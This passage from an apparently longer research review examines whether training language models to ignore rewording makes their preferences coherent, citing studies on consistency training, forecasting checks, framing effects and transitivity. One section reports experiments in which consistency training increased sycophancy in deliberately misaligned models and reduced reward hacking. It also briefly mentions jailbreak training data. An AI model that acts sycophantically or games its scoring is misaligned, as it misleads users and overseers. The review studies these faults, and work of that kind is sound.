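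After consistency training, cues still caused the models to make some errors. Gupta and colleagues reset the circuit's heads to their values on the clean prompt, which corrected between 60% and 91% of those errors, depending on the model and method. Resetting random heads in the same layers corrected at most 12%. Before consistency training, resetting the circuit corrected 82% of errors in Gemma and 65% in Llama.

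They then copied the trained attention weights into the original model, one block of layers at a time. For ACT and AttCT, copying either of the two blocks before the circuit reproduced about half to three quarters of the improvement, while copying the layers after it reproduced at most 8%. This suggests the training mostly weakens the signal that reaches the circuit. A model that first converted every prompt into a canonical form would presumably not need the circuit.

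Part of BCT's effect may have little to do with invariance. As a control, Gupta and colleagues fine-tuned the models on the same answers without showing them a cue. On Gemma, this reduced following of the trained cue by two thirds as much as BCT did, but on Llama it increased cue-following.

The ranking of the methods may not carry over to other models, because the models tested were small and answered with a single letter, and each method kept its authors' settings. Gupta and colleagues recorded their predictions before running the experiments, and 14 of the 27 outcomes they scored matched. They correctly predicted that every method would make correct cues less effective and that the circuit would still carry the remaining errors.

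### Models that become more sycophantic

BCT and ACT copy a model's behaviour on clean prompts, so they help only if that behaviour is good. Irpan and colleagues kept only jailbreak examples where the model had refused the clean request, and they warn that without this filtering the training could make a model consistently unsafe.

Africa and Mani (2026), in *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, fine-tuned open models to show one of four faults and then applied seven kinds of consistency training. For sycophancy, the fine-tuning examples showed users giving a correct greatest common divisor and a model confirming it. The test used wrong answers, such as 8 instead of 6 for 48 and 18.

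ACT raised the rate of sycophantic answers by an average of 18.8 percentage points. BCT raised it by 10.0 points, but the direction of the change varied too much between runs for the result to be significant. Africa and Mani say their results differ from those of Irpan and colleagues because their own models were already sycophantic before the training, so the answers to clean prompts often contained the sycophancy that the training was supposed to remove.

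The same methods greatly reduced *reward hacking*, in which a model exploits flaws in how its work is scored. ACT lowered it by 55.2 points and BCT by 48.5. Africa and Mani suggest that sycophantic answers follow a stable template of praise and agreement that survives changes to the prompt, while reward hacking takes many forms and is easier to disrupt. Prior training also matters, as sycophancy rose by an average of 19.8 points in Llama models without instruction training but barely changed (−0.2 points) in the instruction-tuned versions.

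Since invariance leaves the answer to each problem open, similar training can spread either a good answer or a bad one.

### From one consistency check to another

Forecasting offers a better test of transfer, because researchers can measure many kinds of consistency on the same model. Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024), in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, wrote ten checks in the form "if the questions are related like this, the probabilities must be related like that". Let F be the forecaster's probability for a statement. Four of the checks are:

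- *Paraphrase*: if P and Q mean the same, F(P) = F(Q).
- *Negation*: F(P) + F(not P) = 1.
- *Consequence*: if P implies Q, F(P) is at most F(Q).
- *And*: F(P and Q) is at most the smaller of F(P) and F(Q), and at least F(P) + F(Q) − 1.

A forecaster that assigns a probability of 0.6 to both "the party will win" and "the party will not win", under every wording, passes the paraphrase check but fails the negation check. Paleka and colleagues measure a violation by the profit a trader could guarantee by betting against the forecasts.

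They also built a system that asks a model several related questions and adjusts its forecasts to remove the trader's profit. The forecasts improved on the checks the system used, but not on other checks, and they didn't become more accurate. The system corrected the model's answers without changing the model itself, whereas training could in principle improve consistency beyond the checks it used.

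*Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future* (2025) compares Qwen3-8B, an open model, before and after reinforcement learning turned it into a forecaster. After training, the trader's profit fell by 33% on paraphrases, 67% on consequences and 75% on "and" questions, but negation got worse. Across all the checks, profit fell by 15%. Paraphrase and most of the logical checks improved together, probably because the model became better at forecasting in general. The result on negation shows that a model can become more stable under paraphrase while becoming less coherent about negation.

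The largest gains come from work that targets the logical relations directly. In *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts*, Yuan, Alur and colleagues (2026) trained a second model to read the reasoning behind several related forecasts and reconcile them. This cut measures of inconsistency by 82–90% and improved a standard measure of accuracy by 9.3%. They warn that simply moving the numbers to the nearest consistent set can make forecasts less accurate. For example, if a forecaster gives 0.9 to an event and 0.5 to its negation, the nearest consistent pair is 0.7 and 0.3, which makes the first forecast worse if 0.9 was right.

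*Revealed Rationality* (2026) proposes a training penalty based on a representation theorem like Savage's. The penalty includes coherence conditions that paraphrase training leaves out. The paper also cites a 2023 experiment in which Gregor Betz and Kyle Richardson made small models' probabilities more coherent by training them on their own outputs.

### Could invariance training spread coherence?

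Training a model to ignore cues could plausibly make its answers coherent as a whole. Suppose its answers to clean prompts are already coherent, and its incoherence comes from cues that push different answers in different directions. If training makes the model give the clean answer to every prompt with an added cue, the whole set of answers becomes coherent. This argument has the same structure as Ahn and Ergin's result, in which invariance joins local rules that are already coherent into a global one.

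Andrews and Sarkar (2026), in *Dutch Books for Language Models*, give some evidence for the premise about cues. They asked models for the probabilities of events based on stock returns, and calculated the largest profit that someone could guarantee by betting against the answers. Adding irrelevant details to the questions could increase this profit tenfold. A model that ignored the details should avoid that increase. But the models were substantially incoherent even without the details, and more so when the events had more logical connections. Ignoring the details would not remove this incoherence.

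Training that makes answers more stable can also make incoherence worse. Suppose that a model chooses Ash over Beech, Beech over Cedar, and Cedar over Ash, each with probability 0.6. If we ask each question once, the chance of a cycle in either direction is

0.6³ + 0.4³ = 0.28.

If consistency training raises each probability to 0.9, the chance of a cycle becomes 0.9³ + 0.1³ = 0.73. If the model's third preference is instead for Ash over Cedar, its majority choices form an ordering, and the same training lowers the chance of a cycle from 0.24 to 0.09. Stabilising the answers therefore strengthens whichever pattern the model already had, much as Africa and Mani found with sycophancy and reward hacking.

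The experiments with cues also give little reason to expect broad effects. If the training often fails to carry over when the same cue moves below the answer options, it seems unlikely to affect relations between different questions, which are not part of the objective. Larger models might generalise more widely, and on-policy training or RMCT might do better than BCT. But none of these experiments trains a model only to ignore rewording and then measures transitivity or independence. A direct test would train on paraphrases of individual questions, then count cycles among triples of questions that were not in the training data. It would also need a control model fine-tuned on the same answers without the paraphrases, because Gupta and colleagues' control shows that such fine-tuning alone can change a model's behaviour.

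## What tests of language models show about invariance and coherence

Researchers can also look for a link between invariance and coherence in models not trained to ignore rewording. The tests described here suggest that a model can do well on one property and badly on another, but they give less evidence about whether models that are more stable under paraphrase are also more coherent.

### A framing effect that survives paraphrase

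In *Same Probabilities, Different Advice*, Zhang, Cui and colleagues (2026) built 240 scenarios about risky decisions, such as starting a treatment, making an investment or pursuing a consumer claim. Each scenario came in versions with a 20%, 40%, 60% or 80% chance of success. A gain frame stated the chance of success, such as an "80% chance of success", and a loss frame stated the equivalent chance of failure, a "20% chance of not succeeding". The models had to answer "yes", "no" or "uncertain", and rate the risk of the action from 1 to 5.

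The seven models were GPT-4o mini, GPT-4.1 mini, GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash and Qwen3-VL-235B. Switching frames changed the recommendation in 32.4% of cases, with rates ranging from 21.6% for Qwen3-VL to 63.3% for GPT-4o mini. The recommendation switched between "yes" and "no" in only 0.6% of cases. The most common change was from "uncertain" in the gain frame to "no" in the loss frame.

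Zhang and colleagues then rewrote 32 of the scenarios in a conversational style and tested GPT-4o mini, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Pro on both versions. They also tried two remedies:

| Prompt | Recommendation changed with the frame | Average rise in risk rating under the loss frame |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Original template | 36.8% | 0.363 |
| Conversational paraphrase | 34.2% | 0.363 |
| Instruction to look past the frame | 22.8% | 0.154 |
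| Both probabilities stated | 6.7% | −0.010 |

Chance explains little of the framing effect. When the models answered the same conversational prompt more than once, their recommendations differed in only 7.1% of comparisons.

The framing effect was about as large after the paraphrase as before it. These are averages, so they don't show how often the paraphrase alone changed an answer. But a model could give the same answer to every paraphrase and still show this effect, because turning an 80% chance of success into a 20% chance of failure takes subtraction as well as rewording.

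Stating both probabilities, a simple version of Tversky and Kahneman's canonical representation, reduced the changes to about the level of chance, presumably in part because it made the two prompts nearly identical. Zhang and colleagues point out that a model can still give stable but inappropriate advice.

Some of the changes may also be defensible. Almost all of them were into or out of "uncertain", and McKenzie and colleagues' argument about incomplete preferences applies best to such changes. A user who mentions the chance of failure may also be signalling doubt, though nothing else in the scenarios supported that inference. Even so, a user who reads "no" instead of "uncertain" may well act differently.

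### Choices between portfolios

Buchanan and Foster (2026), in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, measured several properties in the same twelve models. Each question described two portfolios by their expected return and standard deviation, and the model answered with a single letter, without reasoning first. The table shows three of the scores, each with a maximum of 1:

| Model | Label invariance | Transitivity | Menu-independence |
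| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.836 | 0.994 | 0.920 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.797 | 0.986 | 0.327 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.269 | 1.000 | 0.763 |
| Ministral 3 8B | 0.088 | 0.994 | 0.824 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.072 | 0.857 | 0.498 |
| Qwen3 8B | 0.014 | 0.957 | 0.644 |
| GPT-4o | 0.009 | 1.000 | 0.301 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.008 | 1.000 | 0.586 |
| Qwen3 14B | 0.001 | 0.983 | 0.322 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 0.000 | 0.968 | 0.122 |
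| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.000 | 1.000 | 0.503 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 0.000 | 0.987 | 0.802 |

All twelve models also had a perfect score for dominance. They always favoured a portfolio with a higher return and less risk.

To measure label invariance, Buchanan and Foster offered the model the same portfolio as both A and B. The score is 1 if the model picks each letter equally often and 0 if it always picks the same one. A model that always answers "A" still ends up with the same portfolio, so a low score is less serious than it looks. The bias matters when two portfolios differ but are almost equally good.

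The transitivity score is the share of cases in which a model that prefers X to Y and Y to Z also prefers X to Z. Buchanan and Foster averaged over both orders of the options before calculating these preferences. This removes any constant preference for the first option, which helps explain how Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-4o could have perfect transitivity despite having almost no label invariance.

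The menu-independence score is 2/(1 + e^|D|), where D is the change in the log odds between two portfolios when a third that is worse than both is added. (Buchanan and Foster call this independence of irrelevant alternatives, which is different from the independence axiom for gambles.) Gemma 4's score of 0.122 means the odds changed by a factor of about 15. But a model whose odds fall from 1,000:1 to 65:1 still nearly always makes the same choice. This test is therefore stricter than menu-independence as defined earlier, which concerns only the choice.

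Gemma 2 9B is the clearest example of how a model can have some of these properties without the others. It was fairly stable when the options differed only in their labels, and its preferences were almost perfectly transitive, but irrelevant options had a large effect on its odds.

### Choices between moral violations

Transitivity was much less reliable in *Do large language models rank moral values?* (2026), where Wasson, Song and colleagues asked models which of two situations was morally worse. Each situation violated one of seven principles, such as fairness, loyalty or care for people's physical well-being. The researchers presented each pair in both orders at six levels of severity, which gave twelve sets of 21 choices for each model. The models were Llama 4 Maverick, GPT-5.2, Gemini 2.5 Flash, DeepSeek V3.2 and Grok 4.1 Fast, all with reasoning turned off.

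In 36 of the 60 sets, the majority choices fitted a single ordering of the seven principles. Tossing a coin for each of the 21 choices would produce such an ordering with probability 7!/2²¹, or about 0.24%, so the choices were far from random. The other 24 sets contained cycles. Only 8 sets fitted an ordering that the model followed at least 90% of the time in every pair, and 6 of these came from GPT-5.2.

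In 26 of 30 cases, reversing the order in which each pair was presented changed the model's ranking of the principles or which cycles appeared. At one level of severity, Grok ranked physical harm as the worst violation in one order and as the second least serious in the other.

When Wasson and colleagues averaged each model's probabilities over all twelve sets, four of the five models had a transitive ranking. For GPT-5.2, DeepSeek and Grok, this ranking didn't match the model's ranking in any individual set. An example with the three flats shows how averaging can hide cycles:

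| Choice | First order | Reverse order | Average |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ash over Beech | 0.90 | 0.40 | 0.65 |
| Beech over Cedar | 0.90 | 0.40 | 0.65 |
| Ash over Cedar | 0.30 | 0.90 | 0.60 |

In the first order, the model prefers Ash to Beech, Beech to Cedar, and Cedar to Ash. In the reverse order, its preferences form the opposite cycle. The averages still give the ranking Ash, Beech, Cedar.

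Buchanan and Foster averaged over two positions before testing transitivity, so their high scores may partly reflect the same effect. Their task was also easier to answer consistently, because the portfolios differed in only two numbers.

### One ordering or several

People who each have a transitive ranking can produce a cycle when they vote. Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026), in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, suggest that something similar happens in a language model, which may follow different orderings on different occasions. They tested seven open models: DeepSeek-R1 14B, GPT-OSS 20B, Gemma 3 12B, Gemma 4 31B, OLMo 3 7B, Qwen 2.5 14B and Qwen 3.6 35B. The models compared jokes, people in moral dilemmas, the populations of US cities and the half-lives of isotopes. For each task, they gave the models every pair of 50 items in four wordings and both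 orders.

Chawla and colleagues first tested *strong stochastic transitivity*. Under this condition, if a model picks A over B and B over C, each at least half the time, it must pick A over C at least as often as it makes either of those choices. This is stricter than requiring majority choices to have no cycles. A model that picks A over B with probability 0.9, B over C with 0.9 and A over C with 0.8 violates the condition, although its majority choices fit the ordering A, B, C.

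For nearly every model and task, the violations were larger than a single ordering with independent random noise could explain. They were still significant when Chawla and colleagues analysed each wording and presentation order separately. This is strong evidence that rewording isn't the only source of incoherence, because wording and order were fixed within each of those analyses.

Chawla and colleagues then fitted a mixture of orderings, which they report predicted new choices better than a single ordering did. The effective number of orderings for the moral dilemmas was about 4.9 for DeepSeek-R1 14B but only one for Gemma 4 31B, which had 3.1 for the jokes. It was 4.9 for OLMo 3 7B on city populations, a question with correct answers, so a large number of orderings doesn't necessarily reflect conflicting values. One ordering was enough in 8 of the 28 combinations of model and task, so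 a mixture can't explain the violations in those cases. Other possible causes they mention are correlated noise and comparing items on several dimensions.

Wasson and colleagues' results seem to conflict with the idea of a mixture of orderings. Only 13 of their 60 sets fitted any such mixture, fewer than the 36 whose majority choices fitted a single ordering. The model that Chawla and colleagues fitted is a special case of such a mixture, so it couldn't exactly fit the 47 sets that no mixture fitted.

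The difference may arise partly because an exact test is very strict. If a model picks A over B and B over C with probability 0.99 each, any mixture of orderings must pick A over C with probability at least 0.98. A model that does so with probability 0.95 fails the test, although it clearly ranks A first and C last. Pooling answers may also contribute to the difference. Wasson and colleagues' averaged data did fit a mixture for four of the five models. Chawla and colleagues collected answers under several wordings and orders, so some of their orderings may correspond to different prompts rather than different values.

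A model could be invariant to wording without having a single preference ordering, because it could draw on several orderings in the same proportions under every wording.

### Dollar values that don't add up

A model can rank options without cycles and still be inconsistent about how much better one is than another. For example, it might value flight B at $20 more than flight A, C at $30 more than B, and C at $100 more than A. This ranking is transitive, but the first two differences add up to $50, not $100.

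In *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026) looked for such inconsistencies in GPT-5.5, GPT-OSS 120B, Claude Opus 4.8, Qwen 3.6 27B, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B. They described a person's preferences to each model and asked it two kinds of question about flights, apartments and hotel rooms. In the first, the model had to state the highest price the person would pay for an item. In the second, it was given two items with their prices and had to state how much the second price would have to change to make the person indifferent between them.

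Suppose a model answers that the person would pay up to $300 for room X and $400 for room Y. If X costs $250 and Y costs $320, X is worth $50 more than its price and Y $80 more. The price of Y could therefore rise by $30 before the person became indifferent between the rooms. If the model instead answers that Y would have to become $20 cheaper, that answer implies the person prefers X.

Ford and colleagues asked each of 300 questions 15 times. They divided the questions into nine groups, each about one kind of item and one person's preferences, and tested whether any assignment of dollar values to the items could reproduce the average answers. They rejected that possibility in all nine groups for five of the models, and in four groups for Qwen. The typical error of the best-fitting values was between 1.6% and 6.1% of the listed prices for flights and apartments, but between 19% and 45% for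 hotel rooms.

The two kinds of question gave significantly different results in 42% to 88% of comparisons, depending on the model. In 2% to 12.5% of comparisons, they clearly favoured opposite options. This resembles preference reversals in people and is a failure of procedure invariance. Ford and colleagues used only one wording for each kind of question, so these failures don't depend on paraphrasing.

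The test assumes that an offer is worth the item's value minus its price, which may not hold for someone on a tight budget. That could matter for apartments that cost over $2,000 a month. But the largest errors were for hotel rooms, where budgets should matter less, although those questions also had a different design. The test doesn't show which answers, if any, match what the person would pay.

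### How well one utility function predicts choices

There is also evidence that a single utility function describes models' choices well. In *Utility Engineering* (2025), Mantas Mazeika and colleagues fitted utilities to models' choices between pairs of outcomes. A model should be more likely to choose the outcome with the higher fitted utility when the gap between the two utilities is larger.

Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, applied this method to DeepSeek V3.2, GPT-5.4 mini, GLM-5.1, Kimi K2.5, MiMo V2.5 Pro, Qwen3.5 9B and Qwen3.6 Plus. Some outcomes were political policies, and others involved saving a certain number of people of a given religion or nationality, or animals of a given species. They showed the models each pair of outcomes in both orders and held back 5% of the pairs to test the fitted utilities. The utilities predicted 94.4% of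 the held-back choices on average, and at least 88.9% for every model and type of outcome.

Some of these choices were easy to predict because the models almost always preferred to save more members of the same group. But accuracy was still 92.1% for policies, which involved no such numbers, so the choices in this study clearly have a lot of structure.

An ordering can predict a model's pairwise choices with high accuracy even when those choices contain cycles. Suppose a model chooses between ten options and follows the ordering A to J in every pair, except that it prefers J to A. The ordering predicts 44 of the 45 choices, or 97.8%. But each of the eight options between A and J forms a cycle with them, such as A over B, B over J, and J over A. Zhou and Ackerman report that their models passed separate checks for transitivity, which is better evidence against cycles than the accuracy figure.

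They also fitted a separate utility function for each type of outcome. These functions don't show whether a model would weigh lives against policies consistently, just as ranking treatments and gambles separately doesn't show how much to pay for a treatment.

Zhou and Ackerman then tested whether the utilities affected anything besides choices. They told each model that a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if its essay, grant abstract, incident report or translation won a competition. Judges who didn't know about the outcomes preferred the work done for a high-utility outcome 51.2% of the time (confidence interval 48.7% to 53.6%). Work done after a direct appeal for effort won 76.8% of the time, so the models could have done better. A utility function can therefore predict a model's choices between outcomes without predicting how hard the model works to bring them about.

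### From an ordinal fit to expected utility

Choices between guaranteed outcomes don't show how a model would choose between gambles. Suppose the fitted utilities of three outcomes are 0, 1 and 2. An agent that maximises expected utility is indifferent between the middle outcome and a coin toss between the other two. An agent that uses maximin takes the middle outcome, and one that uses maximax takes the coin toss. All three agents make the same choices between guaranteed outcomes. The sizes of the gaps between fitted utilities don't show how a model would choose between gambles either, because they measure how reliably it makes a choice, which may be unrelated to the risks it would take.

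Even a good fit to choices between gambles may not establish independence. Buchanan and Foster scored each portfolio as

μ − β(μ² + σ²),

where μ is the expected return, σ is the standard deviation and β measures aversion to risk. This is expected utility with the utility function u(x) = x − βx². It explained 89% to 98% of the variation in the seven open models, and β was positive for all twelve models.

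A very similar rule, μ − βσ², violates independence. Let β be 0.004, and let the other possibility in each mixture be a return of zero:

| Option | Average return (%) | Variance | Score under μ − 0.004σ² |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 16 | 2,025 | 7.90 |
| B | 8 | 100 | 7.60 |
| Even chance of A or zero | 8 | 1,076.5 | 3.69 |
| Even chance of B or zero | 4 | 66 | 3.74 |

The rule prefers A to B, but prefers the mixture containing B to the one containing A. Mixing with zero adds more variance to A than to B, because A's average return is further from zero.

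With the same β, the scores under the two rules differ by only 0.004μ². Returns in the experiment never exceeded 18%, so this difference is at most 1.3 percentage points, and the rules would probably rank most of the portfolios the same way. A tester would need to offer mixtures to tell the rules apart reliably, and Buchanan and Foster's tests don't include any.

In *Sparks of Rationality*, Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues (2026) tested whether models satisfy the independence axiom, along with completeness, transitivity and continuity. Across several model families, models that reasoned before answering satisfied these axioms more often. When choosing between a sure sum and a gamble, Qwen3-4B with reasoning turned on nearly always took the option with the higher expected value, and it weighted the stated probabilities almost linearly. This comes close to maximising expected utility for gambles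 with known probabilities.

The same model strongly preferred a known 50% chance of winning to an unknown chance. One such choice could reflect a pessimistic estimate of the unknown chance. But if the model preferred the known chance both when betting on an event and when betting against it, no single probability function could explain its choices. Ellsberg used this pattern to argue against Savage's theory.

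Tak and colleagues also found that emotional prompts greatly changed Qwen3-4B's choices but only modestly affected how well it satisfied the axioms. When told to simulate fear, the model rejected almost every gamble. Like Ahn and Ergin's agents, it could be fairly coherent under each prompt and still choose differently when the prompt changed. Asking a model to act afraid arguably changes the problem, so the different choices may not be a failure of framing invariance.

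### Stability and coherence in the same model

Buchanan and Foster scored twelve models on both stability and coherence, although the stability concerns labels, not paraphrases. Label invariance has a correlation of only about 0.15 with transitivity and about 0.24 with menu-independence. Buchanan and Foster call the second relationship strong, citing Gemma 4 and Qwen3 14B, which score low on both measures. But Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite has no label invariance and a high menu-independence score, while Gemma 2 9B has the opposite pattern. Twelve models are too few to rule out a moderate relationship, and nearly all their transitivity scores are too close to 1 to reveal one.

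Wasson and colleagues' results suggest a closer connection between invariance and coherence. GPT-5.2 gave the same results in both presentation orders at three of the six severity levels, and 10 of its 12 sets fitted a single ordering. DeepSeek gave the same results in both presentation orders at one level, and 9 of its sets fitted a single ordering. The other three models' results changed with presentation order at every level, and only 17 of their 36 sets fitted a single ordering.

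Decisiveness could explain this pattern. Small changes in the prompt can reverse nearly even choices and so create cycles. A more decisive model has fewer such choices, so it would look both more stable and more coherent, even if neither property caused the other.

A better test would measure paraphrase stability and coherence in the same model while controlling for decisiveness:

1. Take ten gambles, which form 45 pairs and 120 triples. Ask about each pair in ten wordings and both presentation orders, for a total of 900 prompts.
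2. Measure how much the choice probabilities vary between wordings, beyond what repeated sampling of the same prompt would produce.
3. Count the cycles separately within each wording and presentation order, before averaging anything.
4. Mix both gambles in each pair with the same third gamble, and check whether the preference reverses. This requires another 900 prompts.
5. Compare models, or sets of questions, on which the choices are equally decisive.

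If the more stable models had just as many cycles and violations of independence as equally decisive but less stable models, we could infer little about coherence in practice from paraphrase stability. If they had fewer, training some of the models on paraphrases could show whether the stability was responsible. The test should include newer models and run each one with and without reasoning, because Buchanan and Foster tested models without reasoning, as did Wasson and colleagues, and Tak and colleagues found that reasoning improves coherence.
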